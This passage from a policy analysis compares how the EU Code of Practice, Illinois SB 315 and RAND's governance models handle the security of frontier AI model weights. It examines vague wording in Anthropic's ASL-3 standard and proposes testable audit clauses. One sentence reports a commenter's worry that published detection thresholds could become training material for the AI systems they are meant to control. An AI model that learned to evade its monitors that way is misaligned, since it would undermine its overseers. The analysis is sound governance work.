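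The Code, by contrast, commits signatories to protecting their models throughout the life cycle, including before release, and its rules on weights refer specifically to "unreleased" ones. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act, so it probably cannot create a legal duty that the Act does not contain. The security report is also due only when a model is about to go on the market, so a developer that kept its best model for internal use could argue that it owed the AI Office no report on that model.

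This gap matters more for theft than for most other risks. A model available only inside the company cannot give customers dangerous advice, but a thief can still copy it. It may also be the most valuable model to steal, because it may be the company's most capable.

### State laws in the US

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 share a core template, which requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Only Illinois also requires annual independent audits, which start in 2028. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

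Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state's law defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The law's audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. California and New York use the same two figures, though New York also requires more than $100 million in computing costs.

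The revenue test exempts small companies, but it measures a developer's ability to pay rather than the danger of its model. A start-up that had raised $3 billion from investors and trained one of the world's most capable models, but had sold almost nothing, would not need an audit in its first year. Yet its weights might be as dangerous as an established rival's and its security team much less experienced.

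In Illinois, a large developer must publish a safety framework and update it every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must address cybersecurity, the assessment and reduction of catastrophic risks, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using frontier models internally. Covering internal use narrows the gap that Huxiu identified in EU law. Huxiu notes that Illinois also regulates development, although the main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

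### What an Illinois auditor would test

According to the law firm MS Law Group, the auditor examines whether the company is complying with its own framework, whether its internal controls are working, and whether there are any material gaps. Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to show that it works as intended.

In terms of the argument for calling weights secure, this mainly tests whether staff and systems follow the chosen controls. None of the three questions specifically calls for an attempt to break in or for an independent check of the threat model. How much the audit reveals about security therefore depends on what the developer has promised. Take an invented company where 300 researchers can read the weights:

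| What the framework promises | Likely result of a compliance audit |
|---|---|
| "We protect model weights with appropriate safeguards." | The company passes if it has sensible safeguards of almost any kind. |
| "A second person approves every request to read the weights." | The company passes if the records show 300 researchers getting proper approval. |
| "No more than 50 people can read the weights." | The company fails. |

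The company's security could be identical in all three cases. The question about material gaps might change the first two results, depending on how auditors interpret it. If a gap means only a difference between the framework and what staff do, the auditor is still just checking compliance. If it also means an important risk that the framework leaves out, the auditor could object that 300 people is far too many. The second reading would make the audit much more useful, but auditors would need to know enough about frontier AI security to make that judgement.

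A good compliance audit would still be valuable. It could reveal serious weaknesses, such as engineers regularly skipping approval, and it would make it harder for a company to announce a safeguard and then quietly leave it half finished.

The main differences between the EU and Illinois are in who checks and who sees the results:

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks security | The company, with outside reviewers if its own expertise is inadequate; the AI Office can investigate | An independent third party, every year |
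| Standard | The company's Security Goal and the measures in the appendix | The company's framework, its internal controls and any material gaps |
| Access | The AI Office can demand documents and, where necessary, access to the model | The law sets rules for the auditor's access |
| What the public sees | Summaries where necessary | A summary of the audit |
| What the regulator sees | The company's report, nearly always without redactions | A redacted version of the audit |

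Illinois requires an outside audit every year but has no list of security measures like the EU's. The EU also has a regulator with investigative powers, but a signatory may go years without an independent security review. A developer that operates in both places could have one firm audit its framework for Illinois and test the EU measures at the same time, then attach the findings to its report to the AI Office.

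The consequences of a bad result also differ. In the EU, the AI Office can order a company to correct the problem. In Illinois, customers, investors and journalists will be able to read the summary of an unfavorable audit. The summary will put more pressure on the company if it includes figures that readers can compare from year to year.

### The federal position

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, as the first law in the US to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers.

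The White House accord of September 2026 provides for an external auditor, but it is voluntary. A developer that hired a weak auditor or ignored the findings would break its promise but not the law. The accord could still be useful if it gets developers used to admitting auditors, because Congress or a federal agency could later require an established practice.

### Four ways to regulate AI security

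RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines what a stronger American system might involve. It draws on a study of seven US regimes that enforce security standards in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

They concluded that a regime needs four elements: an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it; security requirements that companies can be held to; a way to verify compliance; and a way to enforce it. If one of these is weak, fewer companies comply and more gaps appear. The requirements should also be proportionate to each company's risk and capacity, and regulators should consult the companies affected.

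By this test, the existing laws have different weaknesses. The EU has enforcement powers but may lack staff, and it does not require regular outside reviews. Illinois requires regular audits, but companies largely set their own security requirements. The White House accord lacks legal enforcement.

Mitch and colleagues then described four approaches to overseeing AI. Under **government-enforced standards**, Congress would pass a law, and a new institute in the Department of Commerce would supervise developers of high-risk models. Developers would register their models, submit security plans and report on risks every quarter. The institute would audit and inspect developers, and government testers would try to break in. The institute could impose increasing penalties or suspend a developer's operations.

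**Authorisation for federal use** would apply only to developers that want to sell to the federal government. It would extend FedRAMP, the existing approval programme for cloud services, and have three tiers based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm a failure would do. An outside assessor would audit each developer, and the government could withdraw its approval.

**Industry-led certification** would be voluntary, but companies that joined would have to follow its rules. An industry consortium would set the standard, outside assessors would audit members, and a public registry would list those that passed. A company that failed an audit could lose its certificate.

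In the fourth model, **self-regulation with government help**, companies would choose their own security practices. The government would share intelligence about attackers, help write standards, and give developers more access to its penetration testers and staff vetting.

| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
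| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are coarse judgements about systems that do not exist yet. Certification and self-regulation get the same rating for burden, although only certification involves audits and the risk of public expulsion. The comparison with older industries is also limited, because a frontier developer may rebuild much of its computing infrastructure in a year, while a nuclear plant changes slowly over decades. A rule that works for nuclear plants could soon be out of date for frontier developers.

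The ranking for security is still plausible, in large part because of government testing. Only the first model makes government break-in tests compulsory, and Mitch and colleagues think it has the best chance of producing defences against states. Authorisation and certification would both rely mainly on audits and scans for known weaknesses. Both also have an incentive problem, because companies can stay out. If the rules for selling to the government became too demanding, a developer with enough private customers could give up its federal contracts.

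### The burden on industry

The main objection to government-enforced standards is that strict rules could slow innovation, keep small companies out of the market and weaken American developers against foreign competitors. Mitch and colleagues rate this approach the most burdensome because the standards would be strict and would apply to every developer of high-risk models.

The objection is much weaker against Illinois-style audits. The law applies only to companies with revenue of more than $500 million, so if an audit cost $5 million, that would be less than 1% of a year's revenue for any of them. Staff would also need time to answer questions, but a company that already keeps good access records should have most of the answers.

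The security itself can be a far larger burden. A rule requiring SL5, for example, could slow a developer's work considerably, so it would need strong evidence that the model was dangerous enough to justify it. A rule requiring SL3 would be easier to defend because a company could meet it much sooner.

Foreign competition is also an argument both for and against security rules. Complying with them takes American developers time, but a rival that steals a model's weights gets the model without having to train it. A developer may spend too little on preventing theft because it pays for all of its security but suffers only part of the harm from a theft. The regulators in RAND's case studies acted on a similar belief that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

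Mitch and colleagues think government-led rules may be warranted if policymakers believe frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter arrangements may be enough if they take a more moderate view of the risk. The four models can also be used in sequence. For example, an industry consortium could test a standard on willing companies for a year or two, and Congress could then make the parts that worked compulsory. Companies might write a standard they already meet, so outside experts would need a real say in it from the beginning.

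## Which requirements remain vague, and whether they should

Legislators have mostly left developers to write their own security standards, so the wording of those standards largely determines what an auditor can find. Two questions show whether a requirement is too vague to audit:

- Could two competent auditors with the same evidence reach opposite verdicts?
- Could any evidence show that the company had broken the requirement?

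A testable requirement lets outsiders see when a developer misses or loosens it. Anthropic's policy once required it to evaluate its models at least every three months, and in 2024 it finished a round three days late. Anthropic disclosed this along with other lapses, such as evaluations that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal, extended the interval to six months and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. The extension may well have been sensible, since rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities, but outsiders could see both the lapse and the change because the policy had set a specific interval.

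A number is much less useful if nobody has defined what it counts. Anthropic's reported share of staff in security and related work fell from around 8% in May 2024 to 5.2% a year later. The company may have hired faster in other departments or changed how it counted these staff, and an auditor could not tell which from the standard.

### Wording that governs the whole standard

The table applies the two questions to the main phrases in the ASL-3 Security Standard, which Anthropic published in full.

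| Wording | Could auditors disagree? | What would show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| "highly protected" | Yes | Perhaps a theft by an attacker the standard covers |
| "most attackers' attempts" | Yes | It depends on what the auditor counts |
| Aligning with guidance "where appropriate" | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Telling management on an "appropriate cadence" | Yes, except in extreme cases | Never telling management |
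| "Develop plans" to audit | Hardly | Having no plan |
| "We expect this to include" | Yes, about whether an omission matters | Unclear |

Auditors who agree on the evidence could still disagree about what "most attackers' attempts" means. Suppose a company faces 1,000 attempts in a year, of which 990 are crude phishing emails and ten come from skilled criminal gangs. If it stops all the emails but none of the gangs' attempts, it has stopped 99% of attempts, and an auditor who counts attempts would pass it. Another auditor might read the phrase as "attempts by most of the groups in scope" and fail the company, because many of those groups are as capable as the gangs.

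Some requirements are vague about how much security is enough. Auditors will agree that a company with no passwords is not "highly protected", but they may disagree about a company that would stop a criminal gang four times out of five. Specifying the attacker and an acceptable chance of success would narrow the disagreement, although the auditor would still have to estimate that chance.

Other requirements lack a pass mark. The terms "independent validation", "sampling-based" and "industry-renowned" leave open who checks, how much and how well, but even if the audit were perfectly specified, no result would count as a failure. Anthropic set no pass mark for red-teaming in its separate standard for preventing misuse of its models, explaining that the right threshold would depend on other factors, such as how quickly the company could respond to jailbreaks.

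That is a fair reason not to fix one number for every situation. But the misuse standard also requires Anthropic to "prespecify empirical evidence" that would show risk is within the accepted range. The security standard has no such requirement. If it did, Anthropic would still choose its own pass mark, but would have to do so before seeing the results.

The phrase "We expect this to include" creates a different problem, because it is unclear whether the company has to do what follows. Two auditors could agree that nobody had sampled any records and still disagree about whether the company had broken the standard. To settle this, the company would have to write "must", or "must, unless the board records a reason", rather than add more numbers.

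A requirement to "develop plans" is clear but weak. It is easy to check whether a plan exists, but a company could write an excellent audit plan, never carry it out and still comply.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its responsible scaling policy, recalled confusion among the company's staff about what "ASL-3 security" was supposed to achieve. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post giving his personal views, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that the goal was achievable but not very ambitious under one interpretation, and ambitious but, in his opinion, not reasonably achievable under another. In practice, the company concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on outgoing traffic. If the people implementing a standard can interpret it in such different ways, outside auditors probably can too.

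Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is still built around a vague standard, "strong" arguments for safety. Anthropic concedes in it that one party's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Anthropic hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time.

### What happens after an audit

Even a precise audit requirement achieves little if nobody has decided what should happen after the audit. The ASL-3 standard left largely open who judges compliance, what the public learns, how quickly the company must fix problems, and what happens to the model in the meantime.

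Anthropic judged its own compliance. Under the current policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer both oversees implementation and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". As a check, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, including to someone other than the officer, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk, but telling the public is optional.

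Neither the ASL-3 standard nor Anthropic's 2025 report on implementing it set a deadline for fixing audit findings. For jailbreaks, the report does give a rough goal of strengthening the model's filters within "days to weeks". Some security repairs take longer because they involve rebuilding infrastructure, so the standard should set different deadlines for different kinds of findings.

The standard also did not specify any audit result that would count as inadequate security. Under the 2025 policy, inadequate security might have required Anthropic to delete a model's weights.

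Anthropic's current policy requires it to keep to the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or disclose noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report. The public could therefore learn about a broken control half a year late. The policy does not automatically require Anthropic to withdraw the model while it repairs the control.

Other industries define the consequences of noncompliance more clearly. Mitch and colleagues found that US regulators often require health-care companies and cloud providers to submit repair plans with specific steps and timelines. A cloud provider that stops complying can lose its permission to serve federal agencies. Regulators seem to punish mainly serious, repeated or wilful violations, so a developer could define consequences for failed audits without shutting down a model over every finding.

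### The case for loose wording

The usual argument for loose wording is that threats change faster than rules. Frontier developers rebuild their systems often, and a list of controls written two years ago may omit the ones that are most useful now. Mitch and colleagues cite US security rules for chemical facilities. The government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for these facilities for more than a decade, and some no longer found it relevant.

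That example only partly supports loose wording, because the chemical rules were already flexible. They set 18 security objectives and let each facility choose how to meet them. The guidance still went out of date because nobody revised it. Specific requirements are also much more likely to go out of date when they cover technical controls than when they cover procedures. A required brand of encryption chip may be obsolete in three years, but a rule that the auditor must report to the board within a week will not be.

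Another premise is that detail helps attackers. When Anthropic published its planned ASL-3 controls in 2024, it kept the descriptions general to avoid weakening its defences. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that published detection methods and thresholds would also become training material for the AI systems they are meant to control.

A requirement can be precise without being public. Attackers can use some details, such as the exact amount of traffic that sets off an alarm, so a company could give that figure to its auditor and tell everyone else only that a limit exists and that the auditor tested it. Many other precise requirements are harmless to publish, such as a two-week deadline for fixing serious findings, because knowing them helps a thief very little.

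Defenders also argue that checklists replace judgement. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may tick every box and assume they are secure. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a fence might lead the university to enclose much of an open campus, when stronger locks on that building would work better. This is a strong argument against prescribing every control, but an auditor could still test whether an unauthorised person can get into the building.

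Karnofsky objects that a rigid commitment can give a company an incentive to do the wrong work, or work that takes far more effort than it is worth. He considered ASL-3's emphasis on protecting model weights a mixed success, partly because protection against a broader range of threats might have been a better use of the same effort.

He also thinks that severe consequences make honest assessment harder. If admitting that a model is dangerous means halting development for years, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that it isn't. This is the best argument for loose wording because it applies even to a well-written rule. A company could reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by having an outsider make the assessment and by replacing one drastic consequence with several smaller ones. An auditor who wants more work from the company would still have a reason to avoid reporting bad news.

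### The case against it

The main objection to vague commitments is that a company cannot visibly fail them. This undermines part of Karnofsky's own case for voluntary policies. He hoped the policies would drive companies to improve because "it would be embarrassing to fall short" of a public standard, but that only works if somebody can tell that a company fell short. Outsiders could work out that an Anthropic evaluation was three days late, but if they doubt that the company is "highly protected", they can only argue about it.

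Karnofsky now prefers ambitious but achievable goals to requirements derived from an ideal level of safety. That change could make failures easier to see, but only if the goals are specific. Anthropic's goal of completing "a strong majority" of an unpublished list isn't specific.

Vague wording also makes it easier to revise a requirement quietly. Anthropic's public changelog described the 2025 change that excluded many more insiders as a "minor revision" to a footnote. A company can also reinterpret a vague phrase without changing the text, in which case the changelog would not show it. Oliver Habryka's dispute with Anthropic staff over cloud providers showed how hard it is to establish afterwards what a word like "insider" was supposed to cover.

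A company can revise even a precise commitment. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that a company hasn't really committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Responding to similar criticism, Karnofsky said he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. He also conceded that the original version had sounded too much like a promise to pause unilaterally. With more exact wording, employees and outsiders would have known from the start how much of the policy they could rely on.

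Finally, outsiders cannot compare companies whose standards use undefined terms. This also weakens the incentive to spend on security. According to Mitch and colleagues, common requirements can make companies more willing to invest if they trust that their competitors have to meet the same standard.

### Prescriptive and outcome-based rules

Regulators in other industries have tried both prescriptive rules, which specify how a company must protect something, and outcome-based rules, which specify the result and leave the method to the company. Mitch and colleagues also describe risk-informed rules, which become stricter as the danger increases, and find that many regimes combine all three.

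| Approach | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Rules for contractors who handle classified US information | Easier to understand and enforce | May not suit a particular site |
| Outcome-based | Security objectives for chemical facilities | Each company can find the best method | Depends on the auditor's opinion of what is sufficient |
| Prescriptive with alternatives | Security standard for payment cards | Clear default, with room for other methods | Someone has to judge whether the alternative is as good |

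Outcome-based rules need skilled people at both the regulated company and its auditor. Small health-care providers struggled to produce the risk assessments that US law requires. Frontier developers have large security teams, so they should cope much better, but they need auditors who understand their systems well enough to reject a plausible but inadequate plan.

Precise rules can also fail when compliance is poorly checked. The US Department of Defense at first let contractors confirm their own compliance with its cybersecurity requirements. In 2019, it audited a sample of contractors and found that they were not consistently following the requirements. Some lacked multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an independent assessment. In the payment-card industry, some scanning tools used to check compliance missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

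Mitch and colleagues could not determine which approach produces the best security, because little data on the regulated companies' security is public. Their research therefore does not settle the argument about wording. It gives good reason to think that independent checking matters at least as much as a rule's wording, and checkers need something definite to check.

The most promising approach is to give frontier developers some freedom in choosing controls but specify the evidence and the consequences exactly. RAND's 262 controls for SL3 are an attempt to specify the controls more precisely too. A company could use them as defaults and replace any that don't fit, provided an independent assessor agrees that the replacement stops the same attack.

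### Rewriting one clause

The ASL-3 standard called for sharing audit findings and updates on repairs with management "on an appropriate cadence". A testable version, invented here, might be:

- The auditor sends every finding to the chief executive and the board within five working days.
- The auditor classes a finding as critical if someone who controls a single employee's account could use the weakness to copy the weights.
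- The company fixes each critical finding within 14 days of receiving it, and the auditor confirms the repair by repeating the attack.
- If a critical finding is still open on day 15, the company takes the affected copies of the weights offline until the auditor confirms the repair.
- The board may grant one extension of up to 14 days and must record its reasons.

Two auditors who see the same emails and test results should nearly always agree on whether the company met these deadlines. They might still disagree about whether a weakness is critical, since that requires judging what an attacker could do. The rewrite still leaves some room for judgement, but it makes it much clearer who has to judge what.

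If the company has four critical findings a year and would otherwise take 90 days to fix each one, the weaknesses would be open for a combined 360 days. Fixing each one in 14 days would cut the total to 56 days, a reduction of about 84%.

The costs could be large too. Suppose one repair takes 20 days, the board refuses an extension, and the affected servers earn $10 million a day. The company would have to keep them offline from day 15 through day 20 and would lose $60 million. Engineers might instead rush the repair and break something else. They might also neglect a weakness that takes two dishonest employees to exploit, because it doesn't count as critical, even if attackers would find it easier to use.

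The rule could also discourage people from looking for problems, since each discovery sets a deadline. This is a smaller-scale version of Karnofsky's point about incentives. Having the auditor classify findings and allowing extensions both help, but a company that routinely used extensions would in effect return to the vague standard of an "appropriate cadence". The number of extensions should therefore be public.

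The 14-day limit is a guess, and a company would need experience to find a better one. The company could set the limit to expire after a year, so that the board has to renew or change it and explain why. This would address much of the concern about outdated rules and make every revision visible.

### Publishing the verdict without the findings

Most of the information that outsiders need differs from what a thief would want. A developer could divide an audit report like this:

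| Public | Confidential |
|---|---|
| Which assets and systems the audit covered, and which attackers it excluded | Network diagrams and the locations of the weights |
| The period, the auditor and who paid | Names of the staff interviewed |
| A verdict on each requirement | The method of attack behind each finding |
| Number of critical findings, missed deadlines and extensions | Technical details of the repairs |

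An audit's scope is as important as its verdict, because a company can pass an audit that leaves out its research cluster. Separate verdicts on each requirement are better than a single "pass", which could hide a serious failure among dozens of minor successes.

Readers would still have to trust that the confidential part didn't contradict the public one. Under Anthropic's rules for external reviews of its Risk Reports, the reviewer comments publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any are material to the reviewer's disagreements with the report. Anthropic could partly solve the problem by applying the same procedure to security audits, so that readers would know whether an independent person thought the missing details mattered.

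A failing verdict could attract attackers by revealing that a weakness exists. Fixed publication dates would reduce this risk. For example, a company could publish results every March from an audit that ended the previous October, leaving about four months for repairs. If a critical weakness was still open in March, the company could publish the failed verdict but withhold which system was affected and how it could be attacked. Delaying the verdict until the repair was finished would protect the company a little better, but it would also let the company hide its worst failures for as long as they remained unfixed.
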